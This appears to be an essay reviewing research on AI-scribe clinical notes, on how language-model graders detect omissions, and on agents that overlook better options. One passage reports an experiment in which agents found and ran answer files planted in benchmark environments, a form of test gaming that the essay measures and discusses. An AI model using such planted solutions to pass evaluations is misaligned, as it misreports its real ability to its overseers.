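Finding omissions in a clinical note falls between the word lists, where a model could see every candidate, and the synonym task, where it had to think of the missing word. If a note leaves out something the patient said, that fact is in the transcript of the consultation, but a grader has to find it in a long conversation and decide whether it belonged in the note. Models that read both documents and gave one overall verdict were good at noticing added or altered facts but poor at noticing missing ones. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but even the best method found little more than a third of the notes with omissions.

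### Notes from AI scribes

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, which a doctor then checks and signs. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 simulated consultations through three commercial scribes. A language model searched the 565 notes for possible errors, and a panel of models tried to refute each one. After this check, at least one error remained in 31.3% of the notes, and at least one omission in 15.4%.

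These rates depend heavily on how strict the panel is. When the same model reviewed a sample of the possible errors twice, it upheld 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. The omission rate, though, is close to one reported by physicians. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported omissions in 18% of them.

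*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, by the team that conducted the census, tests whether a model can detect omissions by reading the transcript and the note. The researchers work at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI systems, and they designed the more elaborate of the two methods they recommend. They published their prompts and most of their data, and they report poor results for a grader from Composo's own product.

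### Notes with a known gap

Measuring detection requires notes with known omissions and matching notes without them. Doctors' own notes couldn't serve as the complete versions. When a model compared 98 of them with their transcripts, it found important discrepancies in every one, with averages of about 11 per note in one collection and 7 in another. So the researchers built their own pairs:

1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and further model checks tested the list.
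2. A model corrected the doctor's note against the transcript and the list. The result was the clean note.
3. The researchers made a flawed twin by removing one fact from the clean note, or by adding or altering one.
4. For omissions, models checked that the fact had gone and that the note still read naturally.

The researchers tested the first step on consultations they had written themselves, for which they already had lists of facts. The model recovered 646 of the 650 facts.

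Removing a fact was harder than listing it because nearly a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the note. In the final check, 44% of attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed, so the researchers included partial omissions too. Of the 293 omissions in the main tests, 150 are complete, 86 leave a fragment of the fact behind, and 57 leave a full restatement elsewhere in the note. Another 202 flawed notes contain commissions, for a total of 495 pairs. There are 112 clean notes. The researchers set aside another five pairs because they had used those consultations to tune prompts.

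They scored the graders in two ways. The first, *paired discrimination*, is the share of pairs in which a grader gives the flawed note a lower score than its clean version, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. For example, one grader scored the flawed note lower in 27% of the omission pairs and tied in 63%, which gives 0.27 + 0.63/2 = 0.585.

A real reviewer has no version of the note without omissions to compare against, so the more practical test is whether a grader flags a note when shown it alone. The test measures the grader's detection rate, which is the share of notes with omissions that it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean notes that it flags. The researchers call detection usable if the false-alarm rate is at most 10% and the detection rate is clearly higher.

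### Eight graders and the attempts to fix them

The eight main graders all used GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off. They differed in whether the prompt asked only about accuracy or also about completeness, whether the answer was a yes or no or a score from 0 to 10, and whether the researchers asked once or combined eight answers. Paired discrimination was between 0.79 and 0.94 for commissions but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions. None of the eight gave usable detection on single notes.

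The table shows four of them. Each differs from the one above it in a single respect.

| Grader | Commissions (paired) | Omissions (paired) | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, yes or no, asked once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy and completeness | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Score instead of yes or no | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
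| Asked eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Asking the grader about completeness raised its detection rate from 9.6% to 40.3%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 8.9% to 31.8%. Suppose that 154 notes in 1,000 have an omission, as in the census, and that the rest are clean. This grader would flag 62 of the 154 and 269 of the other 846, so 19% of its flags would be right, which is only slightly better than the 15% expected from flagging notes at random. Asking for a score made the grader object less often to both kinds of note, and combining eight answers left the detection and false-alarm rates close together.

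Composo's own grader had an instruction not to treat omissions as errors. Deleting it didn't improve detection, but then adding an instruction to report important omissions raised the detection rate from 13.1% to 25.6% without increasing false alarms. However, the false-alarm rate was already 12.1%, above the researchers' limit.

They also tried GEPA, a program that searches for better prompts. It runs a prompt on examples, has a model analyze the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and favors the rewrites that score better. GEPA started from the kind of prompt in the last two rows of the table and raised paired discrimination on omissions from 0.615 to 0.688 on the 20 consultations it used to choose among prompts. On 47 new consultations, the winning prompt scored 0.626 and the original 0.622, so the apparent improvement was probably luck on a small sample.

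Like Fu and colleagues, the researchers attribute graders' difficulty with omissions to the fact that missing information leaves nothing to examine. Changing the wording or answer format can make a grader object more often, but it doesn't specify what to look for.

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when models judged whether a medical chatbot's answers were complete. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review more than 90% of all answers. When a model and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6% of the time. Many of the models' correct verdicts may therefore have been lucky flags, like those in the two-step model.

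Gemini 3.1 Pro had some success on single notes. With the prompt from the third row of the table, it flagged 19.9% of the notes with omissions and only 2.1% of the clean ones. It was still much better at commissions (0.961) than at omissions (0.683). Some of its advantage over GPT-5.4 may come from reasoning, which the researchers couldn't turn off completely for Gemini.

### Listing the facts first

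A better approach was to do what the researchers had done when they built the benchmark. Their *pipeline* has five steps:

1. A model lists the medically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It finds 39 on average.
2. A second model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. A fact is critical if getting it wrong could change the patient's care or create a safety risk.
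3. The grader looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. A model looks again for the absent facts, and can overturn a verdict only by quoting the note.
5. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

One of the deleted facts was an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. A grader asked only whether the note is complete has to generate the allergy as a possible omission. In the pipeline, the allergy is already on the list, so the grader only has to check the note for it. The method replaces one open question with about 38 closed ones. This raises *g* in the two-step model because the transcript supplies the candidates.

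The last step matters because a single missing fact hardly changes an average. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts, and notes with omissions contained 92.9%. On the 47 consultations held out for testing, flagging notes with a low average caught 7.6% of the omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Using the same verdicts, flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate. Extending the rule to supporting facts raised detection to 59.0% on the full benchmark, but it also flagged 35.7% of the clean notes, because good notes often leave out less important facts.

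The second method used a prompt that GEPA had written in an earlier search. The prompt told the grader to make a mental inventory of the important facts before checking the note. It did badly at first, flagging 23.0% of the notes with omissions and 21.9% of the clean ones, but the researchers had tested it with reasoning turned off, which left the model little room to make the inventory. With reasoning turned on, the grader gave most clean notes a perfect 10, so the researchers could flag any note that scored lower.

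| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with omissions flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes with critical omissions flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Flagged when a full restatement remains | 0 of 57 | 4 of 57 |
| Commissions (paired) | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| Cost of one run | $0.45 | $0.046 |

The single prompt's detection and false-alarm rates are based on the majority verdict of three runs, which would cost about $0.14 per note. Even with three runs, the single prompt is cheaper than the pipeline and finds more omissions, but its flags are less reliable. If 154 of 1,000 notes were flawed, about 62% of the pipeline's flags would be correct, compared with 52% of the single prompt's.

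The pipeline's flags are also easier to check. A doctor who is told that the note omits the clindamycin allergy can confirm it in moments, but a doctor given only a score of 9 has to reread the whole transcript. The single prompt does ask for a list of omissions, but the researchers used only the score, so they don't report how often the list included the right fact.

Both methods miss nearly all the omissions where the removed fact is still fully stated elsewhere in the note, usually under a different heading. For instance, a missing examination result may still appear in the doctor's reasoning about the diagnosis. It is debatable whether a grader should flag such a note, because someone who reads all of it can still find the fact. Missing the omissions that leave only a fragment of the fact is a clearer failure. The single prompt caught 27.9% of these, compared with 53.3% of the omissions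 that removed the fact completely.

The pipeline is also poor at detecting invented facts, since adding one to a note doesn't remove any of the facts on the pipeline's list. Anyone using it would need a second grader to check accuracy.

### The list, the verdicts and time to reason

To find out why the pipeline works, the researchers gave an ordinary grader the pipeline's list of facts but still asked for one overall score. They also tested the effect of reasoning. The table gives paired discrimination on the 131 omissions in the 47 test consultations.

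| Grader | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| One overall score, with the list of facts | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| A verdict on each fact | 0.786 | not tested |

Without reasoning, the list accounts for 0.064 of the total improvement of 0.216, or about 30%, and the fact-by-fact verdicts account for the other 70%. This split is rough because the researchers ran the grader with the list only once, and three runs of the ordinary grader ranged from 0.508 to 0.603. Still, it suggests that a reviewer who has a checklist should answer each item separately rather than read the list and form an overall impression.

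Reasoning closed nearly half the gap between the ordinary grader and the pipeline. It barely improved the best hand-written prompt, which went from 0.635 to 0.649. Reasoning also improved performance on commissions, so performance on omissions was still worse. On the word lists, by contrast, a little reasoning removed most of GPT-5.1's difficulty, perhaps because 15 words are much easier to go through than a whole consultation.

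The GEPA prompt may owe its success mainly to reasoning, not to its instruction to list the facts first. An ordinary prompt with the same amount of reasoning matched it in paired discrimination (0.670 and 0.669), though the researchers didn't test whether the ordinary prompt would also give clean notes a perfect score and so provide a usable rule for flagging. The researchers take it as a good sign that two different methods both ended up listing the facts first, but this result weakens that argument.

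The pipeline's success could also be partly circular, because both the pipeline and the benchmark rely on a model's list of facts from the transcript. To check this, the researchers built a cruder version with different prompts and had another model list the facts. It scored 0.801 on the same pairs, so the pipeline's lead doesn't depend on its prompts or on the model that lists the facts. A doctor on the team also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and an ordinary grader disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten. But no doctor outside the team has judged whether the omissions in the benchmark are real failures of documentation.

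### Notes from real scribes

The detection and false-alarm rates changed greatly on real scribes' notes. The researchers applied the same flagging rules to 87 notes from the census in which the panel had confirmed an omission and 174 in which it had confirmed no errors.

| Grader | Notes with a confirmed omission flagged | Notes with no confirmed error flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight | 29.9% | 9.8% |
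| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Some of the flags in the last column may be correct, because the panel was strict and a note with no confirmed error can still be incomplete. The pipeline marked an average of 2.0 facts as absent from each real note, compared with 1.1 for the benchmark notes, most of which were missing only one fact by design. Measuring how much of the increase is false alarms would require a reliable set of complete notes.

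When it flagged only notes that scored below 8, the single prompt had a detection rate of 32.2% and flagged 5.2% of the other notes. It detected slightly more than the best of the eight graders, with about half the false alarms. However, the researchers chose this threshold using the same notes, so it may do worse on new ones. They didn't try to adjust the pipeline's rule.

In 34 of the 45 notes that the pipeline correctly flagged, a flag matched the omission the panel had confirmed, though the researchers judged this only by overlap in wording. In all 87 notes, a language model had already detected the omission. The test would therefore exclude omissions that models tend to miss, just as the recorded cases in chess and Go exclude missed options that nobody ever found.

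### Doctors as reviewers

Doctors are supposed to catch AI scribes' errors, but there is little evidence of how well they do. *From authoring to editing*, a framework for training junior doctors to use AI scribes, points out that studies of scribes in use measure time and workload, not whether doctors notice errors. Errors may also be hard to spot from the notes alone. According to *For the record*, a review of this software in dentistry and other healthcare, AI-drafted notes read fluently and score well for thoroughness but can still omit enough to change a patient's treatment.

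In the most relevant comparison, a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that the physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors. The models, by contrast, were much worse at catching omissions than other errors.

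Fox and colleagues suggest that the difference between omissions and commissions is characteristic of models and not of reviewing in general. That is possible, but the physicians had a different task and worked without the source document. If this made it hard for them to recognize altered facts, it could have hidden an advantage on commissions. The physicians were also not clearly better than models at finding omissions, since their detection rate was similar to those of the pipeline and the single prompt on the benchmark. In a study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of the omissions. A fair comparison would give people and models the same transcripts and notes, and nobody has done that yet.

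### When the record doesn't contain the option

Listing the facts in a transcript and checking a clinical note for each one works because any fact missing from the note is in the transcript. The same method can fail to find a missing option in a decision, because the record may not mention that option. If a doctor never mentions a second treatment, it won't appear in the transcript or the list of facts, and even a complete note will leave it out.

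The traveller's friend could apply the method to her emails about the trip. He would list everything she said she needed, such as arriving before nine, and check the booking against each item. This would reveal any requirement she had stated and then forgotten, as well as the night train if a colleague had recommended it in one of the emails. But if nobody had mentioned the train, it wouldn't be on his list, and the booking could pass every check.

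He would still need the timetable and would have to compare each option on it with the chosen one. Similarly, a doctor's reviewer might need a treatment guideline.

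## Tests that compare an agent's action with actions it did not take

A reviewer can use a treatment guideline to find options that a doctor never mentioned. Researchers have built similar lists to score the actions an AI system failed to recommend. Others have given agents a better option to see whether they would use it, or had agents propose alternatives and try them out. In these tests, supplying a better option often wasn't enough, because agents ignored options they weren't asked to evaluate and evaluated options badly when they still held the mistaken belief behind their first choice.

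### A menu written in advance

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured how often medical advice from AI systems could harm patients. They based 100 cases on real messages in which a doctor asked a specialist for advice, and built a menu of possible actions for each case:

1. Eight language models suggested both good and bad actions, 17,278 in total.
2. A physician merged similar suggestions with the help of language models, which left 4,249 options, or about 42 per case.
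3. Three physicians, including at least two specialists, independently rated each option from 1 to 9.

A system makes an error of omission when it leaves out an option rated 7 or higher, which it should recommend, and an error of commission when it recommends an option rated 3 or lower. For a simple urinary infection, a urine test would get a high rating and a referral to the emergency room would get a low one. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

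The AI systems wrote their advice in their own words. A model then matched each recommendation to the menu, and a second model corrected the matches. The corrected matches agreed with physicians' judgments about as closely as the physicians agreed with one another.

Across 20 language models and four AI tools that search medical sources, systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Recommending nothing would have led to a potentially severe error in 37% of cases. All of those errors would have been omissions, so a severe omission was possible in only 37% of cases. The worst system's 24.6% is therefore a larger share of the possible failures than it first appears.

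The 80% figure depends partly on how many essential and dangerous options each menu contained and how tempting the dangerous ones were, so it doesn't show that these systems are better at rejecting bad actions than at thinking of good ones. The grading was also strict, often counting an action as omitted when the advice implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a system might not have considered part of the question.

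The menu makes detection more like comparison, as the list-then-check method does for clinical notes. Specialists have already judged the urine test as a named option, so the grader only has to look for it in the advice. Judging the options in advance took 12,747 ratings. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which uses a panel of language models as graders, describes the reliance on physicians as a barrier to larger-scale testing.

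An option missing from the menu can't affect the score directly, because the scoring covers only actions that match the menu. If every system overlooks the option, the test records no omission. If a system recommends it, the recommendation doesn't count either way. A system that recommends an excellent unlisted treatment in place of a listed one could even lose marks for leaving out the listed one. Language models suggested the options, so the menu is most likely to lack the ones that language models tend to miss, and the test may understate how much they omit.

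Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study in which 101 physicians each handled six cases and had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for two of them. Access to the model improved the physicians' plans, but they often left out good options it suggested. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, those plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model's advice alone.

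That comparison somewhat favors the combined plan, because unlisted suggestions are not penalized, however many there are. The physicians may also have left some suggestions out to keep their answers short. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that doctors reject many correct diagnoses from a model.

### Solutions in plain view

The physicians had at least asked the model for advice. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested what AI agents do with a better option that they come across by accident. They placed complete solutions in the environments of three standard tests:

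- Terminal-Bench sets tasks on a computer's command line. The solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder.
- SWE-Bench Verified asks agents to fix problems in real software. The solution was again a file in the working folder.
- AppWorld sets everyday tasks, such as managing email, in simulated apps. The help page listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task".

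The researchers counted a solution as found if it appeared in any output the agent received, and as used if the agent ran a command that referred to it, such as opening the file. The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model.

| Test | Found the solution | Used it | Success without a solution present | Success with one present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% | 37.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
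| SWE-Bench Verified | 98.2% | 17.4% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| AppWorld | 97.5% | 0.5% | 40.5% | 43.1% |

Two other models behaved similarly. The highest rate at which an agent used the solution was 50.3% on Terminal-Bench and 6.3% on AppWorld. The small gain in success on AppWorld is probably mostly due to chance, since it is larger than the share of runs in which the agent used the solution.

To find out why agents ignored the solutions, Engländer and colleagues had another model read what each agent wrote in the three steps after it saw a solution. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b didn't mention the solution in 50% of the runs where it found the solution but didn't use it. In another 45%, it mentioned the solution but made no plan to look at it. On SWE-Bench, it didn't mention the solution in 97% of such runs. In one AppWorld run, the agent listed "solution" among the available apps and then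 went straight to the phone app.

Several results count against the possibility that agents deliberately avoided a file called "solution" because using it looked like cheating. The agents said that they preferred their own approach in at most 5% of these runs, and never said that they suspected a trap. This is weak evidence on its own, because written reasoning doesn't always reveal why a model acts as it does. Renaming the file "README.md", a name that agents routinely open, left the rate of use almost unchanged at 37.5%. Giving gpt-oss-120b more time to reason raised the rate on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%.

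The agents could often use the solutions when something directed their attention to them. Prompting gpt-oss-120b to reflect on what it had just seen raised its use of the solutions from 37% to 53%. When the task included an instruction to run the file, it did so 95% of the time and succeeded on 82% of the tasks. On SWE-Bench, giving agents a dedicated file editor raised their success rate from 46.9% to 50.9% but lowered their use of solutions from 17.4% to 11.3%. The researchers suspect that agents with an editor start editing before they have looked around.

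The two-step model doesn't allow for this kind of failure, because it assumes that a grader will evaluate any option it is given. The agents had the solution in front of them but usually didn't consider whether it would help. In the same way, the traveller might walk past a poster for the night train while looking for the airport bus. Experiments that ask people or models to judge a named option therefore overstate how often those people or models would benefit from an option they came across without being asked to judge it.

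A grader would have an advantage here, because the transcript shows everything the agent saw. The grader could list each file and command and ask whether it would have helped. However, Engländer and colleagues didn't test graders. Their agents also used models from 2025, so newer agents may notice more.

### Trying small changes to a failed action

Some agents now look for alternatives themselves. In a system described by Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *COUNTERMEM*, a language model responds to a failed action by proposing up to four small changes to it. The system goes back to the situation before the failure, or to a copy of it, and tries each change. A checker, such as a set of software tests or a program that verifies proofs, then scores the result from 0 to 1:

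improvement = score of the changed action − score of the original action

For example, suppose a database query should find people aged at least 18 but selects only ages above 18. One proposed change includes the 18-year-olds, and the checker confirms that this gives better results. The system saves the correction for later tasks, with a note that it applies only when the request includes the boundary age. Removing such conditions raised the share of harmful uses from 11.8% to 34.2% on tasks that looked similar but needed a different answer.

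Pu and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which mattered. They used two kinds of agent: ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting, and Reflexion, which also writes notes on its earlier attempts. The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points, across mathematics, coding, database queries and logic problems, with gpt-oss-120b as the model. The last row is calculated from their published scores.

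| Added to the agent | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes, saved without checking | +5.2 | +2.1 |
| Proposed changes, checked but not saved | +7.1 | +3.4 |
| Proposed changes, checked and saved | +18.5 | +8.2 |
| Five candidate actions, with a language model choosing one | −1.5 | −5.4 |

Removing the checks reduced the benefit of saved suggestions to ReAct by 13 points. In the last row, the agent had more options but no checker to choose among them, and its average score fell. With a second model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the same approach lowered ReAct's score by 2.5 points but raised Reflexion's by 4.2. So having more candidates didn't reliably help when a language model had to judge them.

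This suggests that judging limited these agents, but it doesn't rule out that proposing limited them too. The researchers never tested better proposals, or more of them, with the checker in place. Saving the corrections mattered as much as checking them, and saving affects proposing because a saved correction supplies an option on a later task.

The system would also miss many of the options that concern a reviewer. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that small changes may not be enough when a failure calls for a different plan. A small change to the traveller's booking would only give her another flight. The system also looks for alternatives only after an action fails. Her flight would have got her to the meeting, so the system would not have looked for any.

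### When the proposer and the judge share a mistake

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) more explicitly separates proposing actions from judging them. One component of the agent proposes actions and another predicts the result of each. The agent also learns rules about its environment, and relies on a rule only after independent evidence has supported it. These rules can correct the predictions but are never given to the component that proposes actions. A control version has the same two components but no learned rules.

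The researchers tested the agent on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home that the agent explores through text. The table shows the share of tasks it completed when the learned rules were its only record of past actions.

| Agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, with no separate predictor | 33.6% | 46.3% |
| Predictor without learned rules | 42.5% | 44.8% |
| Predictor with learned rules | 66.4% | 76.1% |

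Without learned rules, the predictor helped one model and made almost no difference to the other. In one task where it fails, the agent is holding a mug that it has to cool and proposes using the fridge from across the kitchen. The predictor wrongly predicts that this will work. Nothing happens, and the agent runs out of steps before finishing. The full system has a learned rule that the agent must be standing at the open fridge, so the agent goes there first and finishes in ten steps.

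The researchers then used a simulated world called MiniGrid, where the agent must get through a locked door. The key that matches the door's color never works. Another key does, but halfway through the test a different one replaces it as the working key. Without learned rules, the predictor makes the same wrong prediction as the proposer, that the matching key will work, so it never flags that choice. The full system succeeded in 79.2% of 240 attempts. Removing either the learned rules or the experiments that tested them reduced this to one attempt (0.4%).

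Graders in earlier experiments were similarly bad at catching mistakes they would have made themselves. In the medical study, Wu and colleagues found that teams scored 2.6 points higher when the final model reviewed another model's advice rather than its own.

The rules learned by Wang and colleagues' agent made its predictions more accurate and also helped to generate actions, so better judgment may not explain all of the agent's improvement. On new ALFWorld actions, the share of results it predicted exactly rose from 65.7% to 76.1%. The agent could also combine several rules into a plan and take the plan's first step, even if the proposer had never suggested that step.

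Another MiniGrid test shows that the two are hard to separate. When the agent learned rules but wasn't allowed to carry out plans based on them, it still succeeded 57.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the full system on the same attempts. Its experiments accounted for much of that success, because trying keys and doors to test a rule also moved it closer to the goal.

An agent with a mistaken belief about the fridge is bad at both proposing the better action and judging it, as is a chess player who undervalues space. Asking the same agent for more proposals, or for a second opinion on them, doesn't correct the belief. Trying the action can correct it, but after many decisions, such as the choice of a medical treatment, a reviewer can't go back and try the alternatives.

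### How much regret a grader can see

The improvement that Pu and colleagues measure captures only part of the regret, because the system compares the original action only with the alternatives it proposed. Suppose an agent chooses an option worth 6, the best option the grader can name is worth 7, and the best available is worth 10:

estimated regret = 7 − 6 = 1
true regret = 10 − 6 = 4
regret the grader can't see = 10 − 7 = 3

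If the traveller's friend found a 13-hour flight to replace her 14-hour one but never thought of the 10-hour train, the grader would detect only one of the four hours of regret.

If the grader values every option correctly, its estimate of the regret can't be too high, because the best option it can name is never better than the best available. Naming more options can only bring the estimate closer to the truth. But misjudging an option can make the estimate too high. A grader that thinks the option worth 7 is worth 11 would estimate the regret at 5. A reliable checker is therefore valuable even when the list of alternatives is short.

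If a second agent facing the same decision chooses the option worth 7, its estimated regret is 0 and its true regret is 3, compared with 1 and 4 for the first agent. The grader ranks the two agents correctly and gets the difference between them right, but it estimates zero regret for an agent that missed an option worth 3 more. If a third agent chose an option worth 9, its estimated regret would be 7 − 9 = −2. True regret is never negative, so this estimate would show that the grader's list was incomplete.

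Comparing different decisions is riskier. Suppose that in another decision the agent again chooses an option worth 6, but the best available is worth 8 and the grader can name it, so the estimated and true regret are both 2. The grader would report this as the worse mistake, although the true regret in the first decision was twice as large. The agent would tend to look best on the decisions that the grader understood least, so a developer who used such estimates to decide where the agent most needed to improve could overlook those decisions.
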